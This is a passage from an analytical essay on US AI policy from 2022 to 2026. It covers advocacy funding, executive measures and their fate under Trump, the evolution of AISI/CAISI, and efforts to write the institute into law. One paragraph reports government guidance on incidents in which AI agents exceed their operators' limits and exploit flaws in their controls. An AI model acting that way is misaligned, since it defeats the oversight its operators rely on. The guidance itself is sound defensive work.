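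Tax law explains part of this gap. American charities that can take tax-deductible gifts may lobby only within limits. Donors to groups that can lobby freely get no deduction, and many foundations avoid those groups. Even a funder that wanted a statute would have found it easier to pay for research and fellowships. Open Philanthropy made an exception for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* mentions large grants to both the group's lobbying and charitable arms, but doesn't give amounts.

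Lobbying disclosures can't show how advocates divided their effort between Congress and the executive branch either. Filers name the chambers and agencies they contacted but not how much they spent on each, and most think-tank research and seconded advisers never appear. The disclosures are more useful for showing how much the other side spent. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 (Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*), though much of that had nothing to do with AI.

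### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy is the best-documented attempt to influence Congress directly. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* lists Lightspeed Grants and private donors as its first funders. By Green-Lowe's account, it averaged about six full-time staff and reached ten only in January 2025. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress. In just under two years, the Center held 406 meetings with congressional offices, drafted a model law, and had edits accepted in three bills, none of which passed.

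By 2025 the Center needed at least $1.6 million a year. The two grants RAND received in the spring of 2023 would have covered that for more than nine years. After Open Philanthropy and several other funders turned it down, the Center had about $150,000 left in May 2025, and it closed soon afterwards.

Green-Lowe blames funders' bias towards research. The former employee who studied the grant lists partly agrees but also describes mistakes by the Center, which hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lost two founding members in disagreements over direction. A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal for donations pointed out that funders often have private reasons for refusing and little incentive to publish them. Since Open Philanthropy was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation, its refusal to fund the Center is weak evidence that it opposed lobbying in general.

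The dates also weaken the idea that funders gave too little to work on Congress while it could still have protected the executive measures. Green-Lowe recalls that in 2024 donors wrote six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls, and that what limited him was finding people to hire. The Center's funding collapsed in 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. If advocates had too few lobbyists in 2023 and 2024, it was probably partly because suitable people were hard to find.

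### Effort by target

The table gathers the available figures. Some fall outside 2022 to 2024 because nothing closer exists.

| Target | People | Money | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House and agencies | Horizon fellows in at least four departments and the White House; Matheny and Buchanan as officials; RAND staff who sent drafts | No separate figure | The number of fellows; the cost of RAND's drafting |
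| Congress | 15 Horizon fellows in members' offices, more on committees; about six staff at the Center for AI Policy | $1.6 million a year for the Center (2025) | The size of the grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| States | No count | No separate figure | Nearly everything, including spending on SB 1047 |
| Public campaigning | No count | $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety (2022), which also does research | The share that went to campaigning |
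| Research for any audience | 202.5 full-time equivalents (2025) | $97 million to CSET (2019–2021); $15.5 million to RAND (2023) | Which branch the research was meant for |

Research is by far the largest entry, and nobody can assign it to a branch. In the rows above it, at least as many people seem to have worked in or on Congress as in the executive branch. A critic could reply that headcounts are the wrong measure, because one White House adviser can have more influence than a dozen temporary Senate fellows. Matheny and Buchanan held senior posts, and no known advocate held comparable power in Congress. The most influential advocates may therefore have been concentrated in the executive branch even though advocates' staff and money were not.

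On this evidence, the apparent concentration on the executive branch mostly reflects where advocates succeeded. They supplied experts and drafts to Congress as well. A president could sign a version of a draft he liked within months, while a senator still needed majorities in two chambers. The counts do support the narrower criticism that the field had few people whose job was to ask legislators for votes. There were probably fewer of them than the 66 or so advocates of 2025, since that number includes communications staff and everyone at Green-Lowe's Center.

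## What the executive measures achieved, and what remained after January 2025

Advocates' drafts and advisers had the most success in the White House, so the best defence of relying on the executive branch would be a good record of results. Five measures make up most of that record.

| Measure | Legal form | What it did | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | Regulations under an export-control statute | Barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and some tools for making them | Trump kept the framework but let Nvidia sell China some stronger chips |
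| Company commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary promises | Committed companies to testing, security and sharing information | No formal end; Trump obtained a new voluntary accord in September 2026 |
| Reporting duty, October 2023 | Executive order using the Defense Production Act | Made developers report large training runs to the Commerce Department | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| AISI, November 2023 | Office inside NIST | Tested new models by agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic | Still tests models, under its third name, but no longer publishes the results |
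| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Presidential directive | Set terms for military and intelligence use of AI; gave AISI a formal testing role | Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 |

### Promises and reports

Seven companies initially made the voluntary commitments. Eight more joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft was 17%. A company can guard its weights well without describing how, so the low score partly reflects secrecy. But a government can't rely much on a commitment that outsiders have no way to check.

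Trump's accord has the same weakness. He asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November 2026 his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 had more force because it was based on the Defense Production Act. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold in about 12 days. In January 2024, around the order's 90-day deadline, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Act to make developers report.

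The government did not publish the reports, and while the order was in force, no developer seems to have said publicly that it had trained a model above the threshold. By Epoch AI's later estimates, xAI's Grok 3 was probably the first to pass it. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, four weeks after the revocation, so it must have done much of the training while the duty still applied. The duty probably covered some training plans and computing clusters, but it ended at about the time finished models began to pass the threshold.

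In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent version of the duty, which would have required companies to report every quarter on the large training runs they planned for the next six months. It had not finished the rule by inauguration day, so Trump's officials had nothing to repeal. If Commerce had finished the rule by the summer of 2024, Trump's officials would have needed a new rulemaking to remove it, and it would have been too old for Congress to strike down under the Congressional Review Act.

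The Commerce Department proposed the rule more than ten months after the order. An advocate with access to the White House who wanted the duty to last could have pressed the department to start in early 2024, since the rule required no vote in Congress. Starting earlier would have protected the duty only partly, because an unwilling department can neglect a rule without repealing it. Still, the delay suggests that some of the avoidable loss came from choices made inside the executive branch, since the administration could have used a more durable legal form sooner.

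### What speed and access bought

In an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) on 9 December 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said of the order's tasks, "We did 100 percent of those deliverables on time." He was well placed to know, but he was also describing his own work.

Even if the claim is exactly right, it shows less than it seems to, because the deliverables were things like guidelines, reports and proposed rules. An agency could meet its deadline by proposing a rule for cloud companies that no company ever had to obey. Meeting the deadlines does show that the White House could get a large bureaucracy to act. Buchanan said that agencies moved much faster when the president's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, cared about something. In September 2024 Zients and other senior officials called in the heads of AI, chip, data-centre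 and power companies to discuss the shortage of electricity for data centres. Buchanan said that companies had since reported faster permitting.

Buchanan estimated in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, that the administration had also hired "probably more than a thousand people" in 2023 and 2024 to build its capacity in AI. New federal employees are usually on probation for a year or more, during which an agency can dismiss them easily, so many of those recruits would still have been on probation when Trump took office.

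The clearest case for working through the executive branch is the chip controls, which predate the order. The Commerce Department issued them on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a handful of officials arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would determine progress in AI. They could not yet prove it, and most of the government was thinking about COVID, Afghanistan and later Ukraine, but Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to them. Passing a statute on chip controls that early would have meant convincing majorities in both chambers of something few legislators had thought about.

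The officials justified the controls by existing uses of advanced chips, such as work on nuclear weapons and codebreaking, so others could support the controls without sharing the officials' expectations about AI. Buchanan called the policy "robustly good" whatever one believes about future systems. This probably helped the controls last, because a Republican who dismisses talk of AI catastrophe can still want to keep such chips from the Chinese military.

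Buchanan admitted to technical mistakes. He said he would have used the government's 2023 measure of chip performance in 2022, and would have restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, years earlier. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls came in. Buchanan thought the strongest objection was that the Commerce bureau in charge had too little money to enforce such rules. He didn't think this justified doing nothing, but he wished he had strengthened enforcement. He said that even the best defence of the controls is only that they give the country time, and that it gets "zero points" if it wastes that time.

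Trump loosened the chip export controls but did not abolish them. In May 2025 his Commerce Department withdrew a rule from Biden's last week that would have regulated chip exports worldwide. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the government received a quarter of the revenue. His officials later used the same kind of power against an American developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked national security to make Anthropic block foreign users from its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* (2026). That went further than anything Biden did to a model under his AI order, which required companies to report but did not restrict what they released.

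Export controls rest on a 2018 statute that gives presidents wide discretion. The power remains available to each administration, but each one decides how to use it, so advocates who wanted a particular chip policy had to win the argument again in 2025.

### The memorandum and the forecast of continuity

The order called for a national security memorandum, NSM-25, which Biden signed in October 2024. It pushed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the new general-purpose models and limited how they could use them. It also made AISI the government's main point of contact for companies that submitted models for voluntary testing. Buchanan said at CSIS that government funding of earlier revolutionary technologies, such as nuclear weapons and spaceflight, had given officials an understanding of them and a chance to shape them, advantages they lacked with frontier AI.

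Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan, asked which parts of Biden's policy had to survive the promised repeal. Buchanan named building AI and its infrastructure in the United States, making the systems safe, attracting talent, using the technology for national security, and preventing China from developing it independently. He expected the two administrations to disagree about AI in domestic agencies. On the larger aims, he predicted "far more continuity than not continuity", because the details were "not particularly partisan ideas".

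Trump revoked the order 42 days later. Buchanan knew that the Republican platform promised this, so the revocation alone doesn't refute him. His forecast was most accurate on military and intelligence use, which Trump has pursued at least as eagerly as Biden did. It was least accurate on the compulsory reporting duty, which has not come back in any form. Safety testing continued, but the office that did it lost much of its standing. Trump kept most of the chip controls on China but relaxed some of those that mattered most to Nvidia. Buchanan sounded less confident a year later. He complained to ChinaTalk that the activist Laura Loomer had got Vinh Nguyen, the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), fired, and he worried that the government was "going in the wrong direction" on using AI for national security.

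The memorandum lasted longer under Trump than under Biden, who left office less than three months after signing it. Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) says the new memorandum instructs the military and the intelligence community to adopt AI faster. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive turn away from putting governance first. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the drafters of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

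The new memorandum also left out AISI's successor, the testing office in the Commerce Department. Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen senior officials, including the secretaries of state, the treasury, energy and homeland security, but not to the Secretary of Commerce.

### AISI in 2025

AISI took a while to get access to models. In August 2024, ten months after the Commerce Department announced the institute, NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it examine major new models before and after release. The institute then worked with UK AISI to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it published both results before the end of the year. In November 2024, it hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

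AISI's position weakened within weeks of the inauguration. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to the AI summit in Paris a few days later, and Reuters reported that no AISI staff would go with him. The press then reported that the administration planned to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST. The dismissals reported in March were far fewer, roughly 70 probationary employees, but NIST lost many more people over the following months as staff accepted offers to resign. AISI survived, despite a prediction that the cuts would end it.

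In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented this as a break with regulation, but the institute's duties changed less than its name. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, much as AISI had. It also had to examine foreign models, and in September 2025 it published a critical assessment of systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI further work.

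At the end of 2025, Reich's argument that the office was useful to any administration looked fairly good. Lutnick could have closed it without asking Congress, but he kept it.

### CAISI in 2026

The next year was harder, even though the government had more reason to want expert testing. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and limited access to selected partners. That month the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026). The administration was already in a dispute with the company, which had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

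Chris Fall took over CAISI and resigned in July after three months. Portfolio's *Kényes pillanatban érte veszteség az Egyesült Államokat* (2026), a report from a Hungarian business site, says the Commerce Department's spokeswoman gave no reason for his resignation. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI, and in November the office still had no permanent leader.

By June, as CSIS noted, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to pre-release tests by CAISI for national security risks, bringing the number of participating developers from two under Biden to five. But the White House made CAISI take down its announcement of the three newer agreements, then told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026), a Wall Street Journal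 story, attributes that instruction to officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and says it was to apply while agencies implemented Trump's June order on AI testing. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The Associated Press found in November that publication had not resumed.

The office still published some guidance. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' limits by taking significant actions nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises the advice, which includes designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them, and resuming work after an incident only when an organisation's leaders are satisfied with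 the precautions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* (2026) traces the project to Trump's AI Action Plan.

For years, advocates had feared that AI systems might slip out of human control. In 2026, the office that Biden's Commerce Department had founded issued guidance on preventing this, under a Republican president who had campaigned against Biden's AI order. The guidance is voluntary, as most of Biden's was.

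CAISI remained small. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan that it can spend over two years. The Associated Press reported $10 million a year, presumably without the loan. Congress had appropriated the same $10 million in March 2024, so the office's regular funding had not grown while the number of developers it worked with rose from two to five.

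The limited influence of CAISI's findings matters more than its small size. CAISI seems to have tested the model before the Commerce Department acted against Mythos and Fable in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer nevertheless attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people with access to Trump, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. About two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. CAISI again played only a peripheral part.

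Two sources told Transformer that CAISI was continuing the testing and research it had done since the Biden years. Its head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on alignment, or making models behave as their developers intend. So some of the expertise that AISI gathered in 2024 was available when the government first faced a model it considered dangerous, though officials had no obligation to use it.

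The White House became more closely involved with the office in the autumn. An executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force's leaders report to Trump and Wiles, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026). LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reported Clayton as saying that the force would have 120 days to assess the risks and recommend a role for the federal government.

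Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared that politics would influence the test results or lead to their suppression. Others thought that being near the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. The second group has a point, since the president's circle had made the important decisions without CAISI for a year, but this kind of influence depends on keeping the president's favour.

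### The testing order of 2026

The order that led to the publication freeze was almost not issued. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that officials cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had called Trump that morning without telling other officials, and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

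Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

He signed a version on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls it nearly identical to the draft Politico published in May. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences. The signed order gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of the draft's 90 (some in the industry had pushed for 14), and it required officials designing the scheme to consult the Secretary of Commerce.

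The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency 60 days to set up classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and a developer may ask whether its model qualifies. Developers are not required to take part, but one whose model qualifies may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government.

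Trump's scheme is narrower than Biden's reporting duty. Biden's duty was compulsory for companies above the threshold and covered the results of any red-teaming under NIST's guidance, which could include tests for biological weapons. Trump's scheme covers only cyber capabilities, but it gives officials access to the model itself. Biden's duty gave them only reports, and their access to models depended on AISI's voluntary agreements.

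CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, because the five main developers already had agreements with CAISI. Some officials quoted by the Wall Street Journal complained that Trump had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. The order also provided for a software-flaw clearinghouse, which the administration named "Gold Eagle". Portfolio reported in July that the announcement of Gold Eagle did not list CAISI among the participating agencies.

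Outsiders can't easily judge how the voluntary framework works. In November the administration refused to release key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

### Fragile measures, or a recurring need

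The draft order behind the cancelled ceremony was about as mild as a federal response to frontier AI could be, and its drafters had explicitly ruled out licensing, but a few telephone calls still stopped it. The law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that while policy depends on whom the president spoke to last, stability "will have to come from Congress".

The signing twelve days later supports a different reading. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's policy, he disliked regulation, and people he trusted had warned him against this order. He signed it anyway once Mythos had shown what such models could do. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in Trump's two June directives. His reading is less convincing for the national security memorandum, which most other commentators read as a push for speed. But if visible danger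 leads a president like Trump to bring back testing, advocates lost less in January 2025 than the revocation suggested.

Each reading fits some of the measures. Voluntary testing never stopped, and more companies take part now than under Biden. The compulsory reporting duty ended on the first day of Trump's second term, and the government has not restored it, even after Mythos. Disclosure of test results has worsened. In late 2024 AISI's findings on two leading models were public, but in late 2026 the government was testing models from more developers and publishing nothing about them.

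Where voluntary testing survived, it did so because both the government and the companies found it useful. That is some comfort to advocates, but it limits the credit they can give the executive route, because a measure that every administration wants will probably last in any legal form. Legal form matters when a later president finds a measure inconvenient, and the executive route protected such measures badly.

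Because Biden's Commerce Department founded a testing office in 2023, the government had experienced staff and working agreements with the developers when the crisis of June 2026 came. It would have had neither if it had founded its first testing office after Mythos appeared. Yet the people who decided what to do about Mythos seem to have made little use of the staff or the agreements. That was a single episode under an unusually personal administration, and the same expertise may matter more next time. So far, the early start has produced useful technical work but has had little visible influence on the largest decisions.

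A statute would have fixed only some of this. Writing CAISI into law would have prevented Lutnick from closing it, but he did not try to. It would not have made Trump listen to Fall rather than Sacks, and it would not have kept Burns in the job unless Congress had also protected the director's tenure. Congress could, however, have required the office to publish its assessments, except for classified material. The White House would then have needed a legal ground for the silence it imposed in June 2026. Without that requirement, an instruction from a few officials was enough.

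## The record in Congress: was legislation available?

In 2024 Congress considered two bills, one in each chamber, that would have established AISI in law. Each had sponsors from both parties and passed committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

### What the two bills offered

Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, sponsored S. 4178. The printed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), contains both the version that Cantwell introduced on 18 April and the committee's later rewrite. Cantwell's version required the head of NIST to establish the institute within a year. It also raised from 15 to 30 the number of technical experts whose pay NIST could set itself. The institute would write voluntary standards and evaluate AI systems using public information and whatever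 companies chose to share. The committee's version states that the director gains no enforcement power.

The rewrite also changed the bill's wording. Cantwell had asked for guidelines on "safe development, deployment, and use" and on keeping AI systems from violating privacy and other rights. The committee's list of functions refers instead to "reliable and secure" development and leaves out the guidelines on rights. Senators were already moving away from the language of safety almost a year before Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name.

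The House bill, H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who led the House task force on AI. It would have established the institute in law and renamed it. According to NOTUS, neither bill included dedicated funding. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," said Bill Foster, a Democrat on the task force.

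### From April to December 2024

The Senate committee planned to take up Cantwell's bill, S. 4178, in May at a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it. It then pulled the bill from the agenda, as DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) notes, and postponed the markup more than once. By late July Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda. One would have replaced all of S. 4178, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024).

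Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and many other technology companies endorsed the bill in the week of the markup. The committee approved it by voice vote on 31 July (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), so there is no record of who objected. The same day, the committee voted 19 to 7 in a roll call to approve a bill to give researchers shared computing power.

At the markup, Cruz proposed an amendment to S. 4178 that would have rescinded Executive Order 14110. It failed 14 to 12, with every Republican supporting it, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). Cantwell complained that the order was not "in any of the legislation before us today". Cruz replied, in effect, that her bill and several others were ways to expand it. He won some other votes, including one on an amendment telling the president to stop agencies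 from saying, among other things, that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". Critics quoted by IT Brew (2024) thought Cruz was trying to undo protections in Biden's order.

The Center for AI Policy welcomed the committee's approval of S. 4178 and three related bills in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024). But the Senate was about to leave for its August recess in an election year. The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), thought passage was unlikely and guessed that Schumer would try to attach AI provisions to legislation that Congress had to pass by year's end.

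The annual defence bill was the obvious candidate. On 20 September the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee filed a package of 93 amendments to it. According to Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), each amendment had backing from both parties, the Senate's leadership and the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. The Commerce Committee had jurisdiction over AISI. If the negotiators still required such backing later in the year, Cruz had something close to a veto.

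In October more than 60 companies, universities and campaign groups wrote to the leaders of both chambers. Their letter, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), urged Congress to "codify and provide the resources for" the institute before the session ended. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Lockheed Martin and Palantir. From the AI safety side, they included the Center for AI Policy, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the youth group Encode Justice and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety.

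The sponsors were hopeful when Congress returned after the November election for its lame-duck session, the last weeks before newly elected members take their seats. Obernolte told NOTUS that he was "highly confident that at least part of it will be able to move", and Lieu saw "a reasonable shot". Mike Rounds of South Dakota had just become the fourth Republican sponsor in the Senate. Foster was doubtful, saying that Republicans never wanted to sign anything that might spend money or be portrayed as regulation.

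Congress passed the defence bill on 18 December without the measure. Its AI provisions mostly directed the military to start pilot programmes and adopt the technology, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*. Negotiators also accepted a few items that AI safety advocates liked. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* lists a statement that AI must not weaken human control of nuclear weapons, and an AI Security Center to write guidance for national security systems. The bill therefore established one office concerned with AI risk, but not the one at NIST. Also on 18 December, Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the full Senate, four and a half months after her committee had approved it. Both AISI bills expired with that Congress in early January.

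### How near it came

A few Republican senators, including Cruz, kept several AI measures, such as the AISI bill, out of must-pass bills, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). Axios reported that Cruz opposed such bills because he saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

This is the best evidence that the executive route made legislation harder. If AISI had not been announced two days after Biden's order, as part of the response to it, Cruz would have needed a different argument. He might well have found one, since Foster's account of what Republicans would sign applies to any testing institute, whoever created it. But four Republican senators sponsored the bill, so the party had no fixed objection to the institute itself.

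Two of the sponsors were unusually well placed. Schumer was the majority leader, and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on Armed Services, had filed the September package himself. The bill was still left out, which suggests that it came close and that the remaining obstacle was hard to overcome. Passing it through a separate Senate floor vote would not have been easy either. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and the 51 senators in the Democratic caucus plus the four Republican sponsors made 55. Five more Republicans might have been willing, but Schumer would have had to use scarce December floor time to find out.

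The election also left Cruz with little reason to help Cantwell pass a bill before she gave up the Commerce Committee chair. Once Republicans had won the Senate, he knew he would take over the committee in January and could then write his own bill or none. The lame-duck session was therefore a poor time to need his agreement, and the sponsors' confidence looks too high even given what they knew then.

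### Whether advocates began too late

Senators introduced their bill five and a half months after the Commerce Department announced AISI, and the broad coalition letter didn't come until six months after that. An earlier push could have forced a decision before the election, when Cruz didn't yet know which party would control the Senate. It might have saved several months, although Congress couldn't have codified the institute before it existed.

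Advocates could also have asked for a small testing office at NIST in the summer of 2023, before there was an order for Cruz to rescind. Companies were already promising the White House that they would test their models, and senators from both parties were preparing expert forums on AI. A bill introduced then would not have been associated with Executive Order 14110. But its supporters would have had no working institute to point to, and Congress would still have needed to move faster than it usually does.

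It is less clear that more lobbying would have changed the result in late 2024. Several of the richest companies in the world had endorsed the bill. Signing a letter takes little effort and doesn't show how hard a company pressed Cruz's office, but a few more lobbyists from the Center for AI Policy would still have added little to that coalition. People whom Cruz already trusted might have done better, but advocates had few such people, and recruiting them takes years.

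### The stronger proposals

Most proposals that asked for more than a voluntary institute made less progress. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of powerful models, but they did not turn it into a bill in that Congress. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators from both parties proposed federal oversight limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, but they introduced their bill only in the final weeks of that Congress.

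The Center for AI Policy released its model law in the same month as Romney's framework. The model law would have created a new agency to issue permits for the riskiest models and given it emergency powers to halt them. No member of Congress seems to have introduced it.

One bill with binding duties passed the Commerce Committee in July 2024. It would have required transparency reports and risk assessments for AI used in sensitive decisions and critical infrastructure. It mostly covered how organisations use AI and contained little on frontier models. Its Republican sponsor was John Thune, who became majority leader six months later. Some senior Republicans were evidently willing to regulate AI, though not in the way AI safety advocates most wanted.

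Schumer's own effort produced a policy report in May 2024. It set a goal of $32 billion a year for AI work outside defence and left the committees to write the laws. According to Axios, disagreements between the parties became clearer once the committees started on the details.

### The same bill under a Republican president

Cantwell, Young and two of their original co-sponsors, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, reintroduced the Senate bill on 26 February 2026, MeriTalk reported. By then Cruz's 2024 objection had lost most of its basis, because Trump's Commerce Secretary had renamed the office and given it new work. In January Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that codifying CAISI was an "important part of the larger AI agenda". At the same hearing Obernolte called it "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency",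 according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it until 2029. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would also have required large developers to report serious safety incidents and blocked many state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

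*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the draft's authors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The part on CAISI became H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June.

That unanimity required accepting a much smaller sum. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on technical experts. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured more money but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, would have supported the larger figure.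 FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Kratsios agreed in July that the office could use more resources.

The bill had reached the point where its predecessors stopped in 2024. By 17 September the House had not voted on any of the Science Committee's AI bills. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. That week 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

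By the start of December 2026, Congress appears to have enacted no statute for CAISI and no law regulating frontier models. Another defence bill offered a possible route, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on it in late November. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the AI provisions with momentum were restrictions on chip exports.

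This second attempt helps explain why the first failed. The White House wanted the office, its new name wasn't associated with Biden, and by summer Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face had given legislators concrete reasons to act. If a codification bill still couldn't reach the House floor between June and November, Cruz's hostility to the executive order probably wasn't the only thing that stopped codification in 2024. Crowded agendas and divided jurisdictions would have been obstacles even without his opposition.

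The test is flawed because Obernolte was also pursuing codification as part of a larger bargain that included the fight over state laws. A bill limited to codification, with a determined sponsor, might have moved sooner. A vote in December would also weaken the inference, since six months from committee approval to passage is not slow for Congress.

### Stronger bills, and a new majority

Proposals for compulsory oversight have gained Republican sponsors since the summer of 2026. These are the main ones.

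| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Stage in late November 2026 |
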